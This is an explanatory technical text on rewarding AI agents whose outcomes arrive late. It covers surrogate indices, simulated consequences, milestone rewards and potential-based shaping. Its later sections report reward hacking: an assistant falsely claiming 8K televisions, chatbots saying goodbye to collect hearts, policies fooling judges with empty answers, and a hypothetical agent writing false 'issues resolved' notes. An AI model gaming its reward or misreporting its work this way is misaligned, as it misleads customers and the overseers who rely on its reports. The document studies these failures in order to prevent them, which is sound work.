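Large online platforms have found that short-term results usually show correctly whether a change will help or hurt in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months of data in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating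 the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, concluded that being able to run more tests outweighed the loss of reliability.

The workshop participants listed pricing, aggressive selling in games and changes to content quality as exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, the group was more active after one month and less active after two years. An accounts agent sets discounts and affects service quality, so its early signals may be less trustworthy than Netflix's.

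The participants agreed that an index works well only for the kind of change it was fitted on, and that validating one requires at least some long-run experiments. They also preferred to learn indices from experiments where possible, because in observational data a hidden cause can affect both the signal and the outcome. In a 21-month test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

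For the accounts agent, step 4 should therefore include an experiment. Suppose the company once called a random 1,500 of 3,000 customers and now knows who renewed. The developer can compare the predicted gain of 3 points with the measured gain, which would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. This check would probably catch a predictor that was wrong by 6 points but could easily miss one that doubled the true effect.

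A second check is to predict renewal from the signals and see whether knowing who received a call improves the prediction. If it does, the call may affect renewal in a way the signals don't capture. Yang and colleagues warn that this check can mislead when something unmeasured affects both the signals and the outcome.

A predictor also needs new tests as the policy changes. The developer could pause training every few weeks, let the current policy handle a random group of customers, and follow them until their contracts come up for renewal. The first results would still take a year.

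### Simulating what happens next

A company with a new product has no past renewals to fit a predictor on, so it can instead have a language model play the customer and simulate what happens after the episode.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, reward a chatbot's response according to how the rest of the conversation would go. Their *multiturn-aware reward* for response $m_j$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = E_{\,t^f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\bigl[\,R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\,\bigr]$$

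where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the response, $t^f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R^*$ combines the quality of the final result with a judge model's rating of the interaction, and subtracts a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. To save computation, each simulation runs for only a few turns.

Suppose a user asks for a program to split a text file into words. Immediately supplying code looks helpful, but the code may contain unwanted steps that the user has to correct. A clarifying question produces no code, so its reward for immediate correctness is zero. When the reward took into account two or three simulated turns after the response, the question earned much more, because the user's answer led to the right program.

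The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. The table shows the version trained by repeatedly comparing better and worse responses:

| Model | Similarity to target document | Code passing tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on simulated futures | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

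These tests also used simulated users, so a study with 201 real people is more informative. Participants wrote documents with an assistant over at least eight turns, and the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Training for one task carried over imperfectly to others. On a separate set of questions, a model trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

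*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rater but shows them simulated consequences before they rate. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a response right after reading it, so they have to guess whether the advice will turn out well, and a chatbot can make them expect a better outcome by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, a simulated customer asks a shopping assistant about products and decides whether to buy, and a second simulation shows whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A judge model, standing in for a human rater, compares the conversations after seeing these outcomes.

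When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real benefit fell. In one case, this assistant said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said none of the options had it.

The researchers then tested both versions of a Llama-3-8B assistant on 200 people. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

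| Measure | Immediate ratings | Ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better one.

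Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps if its prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant said, because the assistant then gains nothing by distorting the facts. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. This works for televisions, where the result depends on which one the customer bought, but the accounts agent's conversation often changes the result. A compromise would be to give the simulator the agent's concrete actions, such as a $20 credit or a promised delivery date, and withhold its wording.

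Both experiments simulated consequences that are easy to work out, such as whether a product has a feature or what a user will say next. A simulated year of a customer's business would depend on the language model's guesses about budgets, competitors and staff changes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

### Early signals from real users

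Companies with millions of users can learn a predictor from those users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, looked for a quick reaction associated with later use of the company's chatbot. It compared how three reactions were associated with whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for differences such as how much they used the chatbot on the first day. A heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, had the strongest positive association, followed by a thumbs-up, and a thumbs-down had a negative association.

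Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the chance of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. None of those versions had trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show whether the predictor stays accurate once a model trains against it.

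The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested it on at least a million live prompts per version:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the lower weight. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

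Hearts may be a poor surrogate for retention. People who enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts wouldn't make more people return. Ending conversations early might even drive users away. The live test measured hearts, and Han and colleagues leave training for retention to future work, noting that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

An earlier experiment did measure retention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on user interactions at the chatbot company Chai and used it to reject low-scoring responses before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. A predictor of early reactions can therefore improve a later outcome. But the chatbot's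 weights didn't change in response to the scores, so it had less opportunity to learn the predictor's mistakes than a model in training would have.

Developers can also compare several measures as a model changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tracks 15 versions of a social chatbot, from January 2024 to April 2025, using live engagement tests, human preferences and reward-model scores. If the reward model's scores keep rising while engagement stays flat, the developer has reason to doubt the reward model's predictions.

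A recommendation system can use a longer sequence of actions as its reward signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) predicts what a user will do after a recommendation and uses the total value of those actions as a proxy for whether the user will return. Leaving or just taking a closer look at an item receives no reward. For the accounts agent, the equivalent would be to reward setting up a new feature and then using it, but not opening an email about it.

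### Judges, forecasts and noise

A judge can also reward work for qualities that are expected to help later. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), an agent writes notes after each session with a simulated user, and a judge model scores how completely the notes record the user's preferences without inventing any. Training doesn't have to wait for later sessions, but it relies on the assumption that complete notes will improve those sessions. MONA, a safety method, similarly has an overseer judge an action's future value without waiting for its results.

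Some late outcomes require a reward that balances several predictions. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) trains a tutoring system for language learners with a reward that combines new knowledge, retention of old knowledge and the probability that the learner stays engaged. A tutor rewarded only for new material would neglect review. Engagement is included because review doesn't help a learner who has dropped out.

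If the reward is a forecast by a language model, its accuracy limits what the agent can learn. Turtel and colleagues' trained forecaster had a Brier score of 0.179 on questions from Metaculus. For a forecast $p$, a true chance $q$ and an outcome $z$, the expected score splits into two parts:

$$E[(p-z)^2] = E[(p-q)^2] + E[q(1-q)]$$

The first part is the forecaster's error and the second is luck that no forecaster could remove. A score of 0.179 alone isn't enough to tell how large each part is. It could be almost entirely luck, or the forecaster's typical error could be as high as 42 percentage points, the square root of 0.179.

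More data can compensate for random forecasting errors. If each forecast in the phone-call example had an independent error of 10 points, the developer would need about 240 customers in each group instead of 150. An error that always favours the same action is worse, because more data doesn't reduce it. If the forecaster overrates calls by 3 points, a useless call appears to raise renewals by 3 points.

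Averaging several forecasts of the same case removes only the random part of their error. Taking the median of several forecasts barely improved the score of Turtel and colleagues' untrained model, so random differences between forecasts caused little of its error.

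## Milestone and progress rewards

With a milestone reward, the developer rewards the agent for something that has already happened, such as a resolved complaint or a customer's first use of a new feature. The developer can confirm the event from the logs the same day, whereas nobody can check a forecast of a renewal until the contract is due for renewal. But the developer still has to assume that the event makes a renewal more likely.

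Process rewards score every step, often using a learned model. *AgentPRM* (2025), for example, rates a step partly by the chance of eventual success after it, which a critic also estimates.

### Where milestones come from

There are several ways to divide a task into intermediate states that a developer can check:

- The developer can write rules. In ALFWorld, a rule can detect from the simulator's reply that the agent has picked up a pan.
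- A rubric can list the parts of the finished work, as in KLong's training.
- A language model can write milestones for each task and judge whether the agent reached them. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, use Gemini 2.5 Pro for both jobs.
- Successful rollouts can supply them. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, have a model extract the key steps from an attempt that worked, then revise the list when the agent finds a better route.

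The final test may also contain usable milestones. For example, a program that grades a flight booking might check the route and the budget separately. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces each check to the actions that satisfied or violated it and adjusts those actions' advantages. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 91.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. The method depends on a final test with several parts, so it doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no outcome such as a renewal.

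### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress can teach an agent to go in circles. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment that rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add progress rewards without this problem. The developer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

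$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the accounts agent can reopen a complaint that it has resolved. A naive scheme gives a reward of 1 each time the agent resolves the complaint. The shaped scheme uses $\gamma = 1$ and a potential that is 1 while the complaint is resolved and the contract has not ended, and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Naive payment | Shaped payment |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the complaint | +1 | +1 |
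| Reopen it | 0 | −1 |
| Resolve it again | +1 | +1 |
| Reopen it | 0 | −1 |
| Resolve it a third time | +1 | +1 |
| Contract ends | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 |

The agent triples its reward by repeating itself under the naive scheme but gains nothing under the shaped one. Shaping also removes the gain from padding. If a developer gave a reward of 0.1 for every message sent while the complaint remained resolved, 20 pleasantries would earn 2, but with shaping each would earn 1 − 1 = 0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus also prevents repeated rewards but can still change which rollouts training favours.

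The intermediate potentials cancel, as the critic's predictions do in GAE, so the discounted sum of the shaped payments over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, and the final potential is zero if the task has ended. Shaping therefore lowers the expected return of every action in a given situation $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best, however badly the developer chose the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a developer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will preserve the best policy.

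*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the potential may depend on history, such as which milestones the agent has already reached. But the classical guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed during training (Bahrpeyma, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and a learned progress model usually changes.

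Shaping can speed up learning by giving useful feedback before the task ends, but it has no effect on plain GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so with $\gamma = 1$ shaping lowers each total reward by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's average removes the change. To benefit from milestones, a GRPO-style method has to assign credit to individual steps or give up the guarantee.

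### When the rollout stops early

If recording stops on 2 March, the last row of the table never happens. An agent that leaves the complaint resolved keeps a payment of 1, while one that leaves it open gets 0. In general, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains, a rollout that stops after $H$ steps has a shaped return of

$$R + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

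where $R$ is the original return up to that point. The agent influences $s_H$, so training now favours ending the day in a situation with a high potential. The progress reward has become a prediction of the outcome.

If the potential is the critic's predicted return, the $20 credit from the earlier example has a shaped return of −20 + 830 − 780 = $30, the same misleading advantage that bootstrapping gave.

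Setting the last potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that all rollouts that miss the goal then get the same return. No one-day rollout contains a renewal, so the accounts agent would learn nothing about renewals from its milestones. The developer therefore has to choose between keeping the guarantee and training on progress the same day.

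### BEACON

BEACON gives up the guarantee in order to credit parts of an attempt separately. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, an ICML 2026 paper, describe the method:

1. Detect milestones from the environment's responses and cut each rollout into segments that end at them.
2. Give the action that reaches a milestone a fixed reward, and give each earlier action in that segment 95% of the reward of the action after it. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.
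3. Compare each action's reward with the average reward per step in the same segment, using only attempts that reached the same milestone.
4. Add this segment advantage to GRPO's advantage, which comes from the final result.

With the default equal weighting, the advantage of an action at time $t$ in segment $k$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = A^{\text{traj}} + (r_t - \bar{r}_k)$$

where $A^{\text{traj}}$ is GRPO's advantage, $r_t$ is the action's milestone reward and $\bar{r}_k$ is the average from step 3.

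Suppose one attempt takes three steps to pick up a pan and another takes six, and the milestone is worth 1. Their rewards average 0.951 and 0.883 per step, and the mean of those two averages, $\bar{r}_k$, is 0.917. The step that picks up the pan gets a segment advantage of +0.083 in both attempts, but the first step gets −0.014 in the short attempt and −0.143 in the long one. The raw rewards would favour padding, since they total 5.30 for the long attempt and 2.85 for the short one. After subtracting $\bar{r}_k$ from each step's reward, the totals are −0.20 for the long attempt and +0.10 for the short one.

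An attempt that picks up a pan and later fails the task can still teach the agent how to pick up the pan. At the end of GRPO training on ALFWorld, 39% of attempts reached a milestone but received no reward because they failed the task. BEACON raised the share of attempts that gave a useful training signal from 23.7% to 82.0%.

The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. GiGPO compares attempts that passed through the same situation.

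| Benchmark | GRPO, 1.5B | GiGPO, 1.5B | BEACON, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | GiGPO, 7B | BEACON, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 90.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1 | 25.8 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 |

The gains are largest on long tasks, but "long" here means that the shortest solution takes more than seven steps. The scores for long tasks are identical to those for one task type, in which the agent has to find two objects, so they may reflect the task type as much as the length. Each result comes from a single random seed and 128 test attempts.

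The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method for the smaller model:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Half the milestones missing | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Milestones at random positions | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Reward only for the action that reaches the milestone | 81.2 | 62.1 |
| Equal reward for every action in a completed segment | 71.8 | 64.1 |
| Without the advantage from the final result | 23.4 | 67.9 |
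| Without the segment advantage (GRPO) | 72.8 | 56.8 |

Random milestones hardly improved on GRPO, so the benefit depends on choosing meaningful ones. Training on milestones alone, without the final result, is the case most relevant to delayed outcomes. On ALFWorld, an agent trained this way often learned to reach the milestones in ways that led to failure. On WebShop, where milestones matched success more closely, it still beat GRPO. A developer who updates the accounts agent before the renewals arrive is also training on milestones alone, but doesn't know which benchmark the work resembles.

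BEACON also assumes that once the agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. That is reasonable for picking up a pan, but less so for resolving a customer's complaint. An agent can do that by fixing the fault or by promising a feature that will never arrive, and the two customers will probably behave differently months later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption weakens when resources carry over between segments, and they rely on the final result to keep training directed at the overall goal.

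### Learned progress and adaptive milestones

MiRA, the web-agent method of Wang, Gooding and colleagues, turns milestones into a continuous measure of progress. If the agent completes the first of four subgoals at step 4 and the second at step 8, its progress at step 6 is halfway between 25% and 50%. A model trained on successful rollouts predicts this progress, and the agent receives a reward for each action proportional to the change in the prediction. Training also uses the final result.

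A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with MiRA completed 43.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of website tasks. The same model trained with WebRL, an earlier method, completed 35.1%. On the full set of 812 tasks, the model completed 30.4% with MiRA and 24.0% with WebRL. The researchers state that the classical guarantee doesn't cover their method. Giving progress too much weight lowered the success rate. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an earlier version of the work, adds that the progress reward doesn't help if the agent can't reach the first subgoal.

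Zheng and colleagues' phone-agent method updates its milestones as the agent improves. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.8% to 44.0%. Training on final results alone reached 39.7%, a process reward 36.2%, and fixed milestones written by people 41.4%. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones did better than the adaptive ones, 63.0% against 61.1%, so adaptation may mainly save the work of writing milestones. Adaptation also needs successful rollouts to learn from, and the accounts agent has none until its first contracts come up.

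### Milestones compared with predicted outcomes

A milestone is easier to check than a forecast. The developer can see in a log whether a customer set up a feature, but can't check whether that customer's chance of renewing was 83%. A new company can also choose milestones before it has any renewal data.

Milestones build in the developer's assumptions about how to reach the outcome. If the agent finds that a customer doesn't need the new feature and recommends a simpler solution, it misses the milestone even if the customer is more likely to stay. A predictor fitted to past customers could reward that advice, provided that some of them had received it. The subgoals in MiRA have the same limitation, since only 60% of successful attempts completed all of them.

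Milestone rewards also require some prediction. Someone has to set their weights, deciding for example whether resolving a complaint is worth more than setting up a feature, and for a rollout that stops early those weights act as a forecast. A developer with data on past renewals can estimate the weights by using the predicted chance of renewal as the potential, but a developer without that data has to guess.

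### Testing milestones after training

A milestone that predicted success before training may no longer predict it once the agent pursues that milestone. Wang, Gooding and colleagues therefore tested their subgoals on attempts by an agent already trained with MiRA. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. When a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, the successful attempt had completed a larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Easy tasks may explain some of this relationship, because agents complete both the subgoals and the task on them. Comparing attempts at the same task would be a stricter test.

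Even a milestone that still predicts renewal may no longer be worth pursuing. Suppose training teaches the accounts agent to persuade twice as many customers to set up a feature. These invented figures are for 1,000 customers before training and 1,000 similar ones after it:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the feature | 400, of whom 360 renew (90%) | 800, of whom 650 renew (81%) |
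| Did not set it up | 600, of whom 420 renew (70%) | 200, of whom 140 renew (70%) |
| Total renewals | 780 | 790 |

Customers who set up the feature are still more likely to renew than those who don't. Doubling their number would have raised renewals to 860 if the old rates had held, but the extra 400 customers renewed only slightly more often than they would have without the feature. The developer should therefore check whether the renewal rate among customers who reach the milestone has fallen, as well as whether it is higher than everyone else's.

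In a simulator, the developer can test a milestone's effect by replaying from a saved point, as with hindsight credit. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this for individual decisions by a search agent. To limit the number of replays, they replay only a random sample of decisions and use the results to correct a model that estimates the value of every decision. In a small environment where the true values were known, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

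The developer can have the trained agent encourage a random half of real customers to set up the feature, then compare the two halves' renewal rates a year later. With 1,000 customers in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the real gain of 1 point from the expected 8.

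## How agents exploit a flawed predictor

An agent can raise its predicted outcomes without making any customer more likely to renew. Suppose a forecaster reads the accounts agent's log each evening and estimates each customer's chance of renewing. Human account managers who ended a log with a confident note, such as "all issues resolved", had usually resolved the issues, so the forecaster gives higher estimates when a log ends with such a note. The agent can then learn to write the note whatever happened that day. Customers never see the note, so it doesn't affect whether they renew.

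### Picking the best-looking plan

Some disappointment is unavoidable even if the agent never looks for errors. Suppose it drafts 16 plans for a difficult customer and carries out the one with the highest predicted quality. The plans' true quality $X$ and the predictor's error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Predicted quality $X + Z$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan looks 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 better than average. Its expected true quality is

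$$E[X \mid X+Z = 2.5] = 2.5 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} = 2.5 \times \frac{1}{1+1} = 1.25$$

Half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is luck, but the plan is still better than average. With errors like these, plans with higher predictions always have higher expected quality.

That stops being true if the predictor makes very large errors on a few plans. Suppose one plan in 100 includes a false closing note, and the predictor rates these plans above every honest plan. Their true quality is −1, because the agent writes the note instead of doing the work.

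| Plans to choose from | True quality of the choice, no false notes | True quality, 1% false notes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.0 |

A wider search is more likely to include a false note, and the predictor always picks it. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because giving a false note a high reward makes false notes more common in later rollouts.

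### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline with GPT-3-series models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences. They then optimized answers against each proxy and checked them with the larger model.

They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL} = E_\pi[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})]$, which is zero if the two policies are identical. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, the true score followed one formula when they picked the best of $n$ answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

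$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both methods, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, but the values of these constants differ between the methods. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them for longer. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

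*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline with these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the proxy's training data matters. They used Qwen3 proxies and a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

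$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the proxy trained on and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Extra data therefore helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by about 12%. In their experiments, the peak true score fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ very closely, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the experiments don't test what happens when a policy trains against the proxy.

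In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments and Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Each model learned from grades given by a copy of itself, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At the peak, Haiku 4.5 had gained only 39% as much as it did when trained directly on the expert's scores, and Qwen3-8B only 8%.

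### Judges that accept empty answers

Sometimes the error an agent exploits is very simple. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced a failed training run to a policy that had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, marked these openers as correct even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. On some benchmarks, GPT-4o accepted a response consisting of a single colon up to 35% of the time.

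Newer judge models vary in how often they accept empty or formulaic answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the single character "{" as the answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 empty or formulaic answers they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

A judge's flaw matters only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a flaw's *exposure*, the number of undeserved rewards it should bring per update:

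$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per update, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per update. A pattern that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner.

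In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. Exploitation took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded responses, and only on hard problems. The judge accepts few responses to hard problems, so GRPO gives each accepted response a large advantage. By analogy, the accounts agent would be most likely to learn to write false notes when handling customers it rarely manages to keep.

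The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training data, because their 1.5-billion-parameter policy otherwise hardly ever produced them and exploited nothing within 300 updates. A more capable policy could find errors that nobody had listed. Blocking a known flaw may not help for long. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had prevailed in two earlier runs, the policy began exploiting another only 10 and 20 updates later.

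### Exploiting a critic or a simulator

A policy can also exploit a critic that stands in for missing rewards. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a small language model to reach the number 24 by combining four given numbers. A critic predicted success partway through each answer, and the policy trained on that prediction. When the researchers kept updating the critic on real results, accuracy ended at 57.5%. When they left it fixed, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, even as the critic's predictions of success approached certainty.

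Both runs began with the same critic, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with real results, so a good score on existing data did not prevent the collapse. The collapse was probably faster than it would be with PPO, however, because the method adjusts the model along the critic's gradient, which leads directly to the critic's errors.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version in a setting closer to the accounts agent. A language model simulated the online store WebShop and predicted whether each purchase met the customer's requirements. The researchers replayed the agent's actions in the real benchmark to check these predictions. The simulator wrongly predicted success in 37 of 1,024 attempts after 30 updates and in 131 after 75 updates, while wrong predictions of failure stayed between 8 and 12. Random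 errors would not have grown in only one direction. After 120 updates, the agent succeeded on 51.5% of tasks, compared with 65.0% for one trained in the real benchmark.

### Ninety updates before the first outcome

All of these researchers could check the truth immediately. When outcomes arrive late, the developer has to wait for them while training continues. Suppose contracts come up for renewal 90 days after the agent's work, and the developer updates the agent once a day using that day's forecasts. If the agent starts writing false notes on day 30, the first affected renewals come due on day 120, after 90 more updates. If the developer ran eight gradient steps a day instead, the agent would be trained for 720 more steps before then.

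In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a flaw that earned five undeserved rewards per update would have reached a total in the 234 to 804 range after about 47 to 161 updates. That is long enough for an exploit to become common, since the simulator's false successes more than tripled in 45 updates.

The first renewals may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the agent handles 100 customers a day and writes false notes about 10% of them, which lowers those customers' renewal rate from 80% to 73%. The overall rate falls by only 0.7 points. The developer needs about 13,000 renewal outcomes before that drop is twice its standard error, and collecting them takes another 130 days. The developer could detect the drop in about 13 days by looking only at customers whose logs contain such a note, but somebody would first have to suspect the notes.

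More training may not fix the problem once the developer discovers it, because Ye and Benton found overoptimization difficult to reverse. Going back to the weights from day 30 is safer, but it discards the later updates, including the useful ones.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Averaging several predictors reduces the errors they don't share. With four predictors whose errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 16 plans has a true quality of 1.58, compared with 1.25 for a single predictor. If half of each predictor's error variance is common to all four, the figure is 1.39, and adding more predictors can't raise it above 1.44.

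*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles helped, including those in a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Forecasters fitted to the same past customers, for example, might all score a conversation too highly because it ends with a confident note. Taking a majority vote over one judge's repeated answers is a weaker defence. Zhao and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop empty answers from fooling the judge and sometimes made matters worse.

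A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the predictors disagree. If their predictions average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.05, subtracting two standard deviations leaves a reward of 0.77. This discourages the agent from trying actions on which the predictors have little data. Earlier theory, which Aouad and colleagues also cite, shows that such caution can succeed where relying on the best estimate fails. But the penalty also discourages useful new tactics, and it doesn't correct errors that all the predictors make with confidence.

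### Limits on drift

Many developers penalize the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. If $Q$ is the predicted value of an action, the best policy under such a penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}\, e^{bQ}$, where a weaker penalty means a larger $b$. Overrating an action by $\varepsilon$ multiplies the odds of choosing it over a correctly rated action by $e^{b\varepsilon}$. An error of 0.1 multiplies these odds by 2.7 at $b = 10$ and by 148 at $b = 50$.

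*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a similar exponential bound for critics. It adds that a strict limit prevents improvement even if the critic is accurate, so its method adjusts the limit during training. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data the predictor has.

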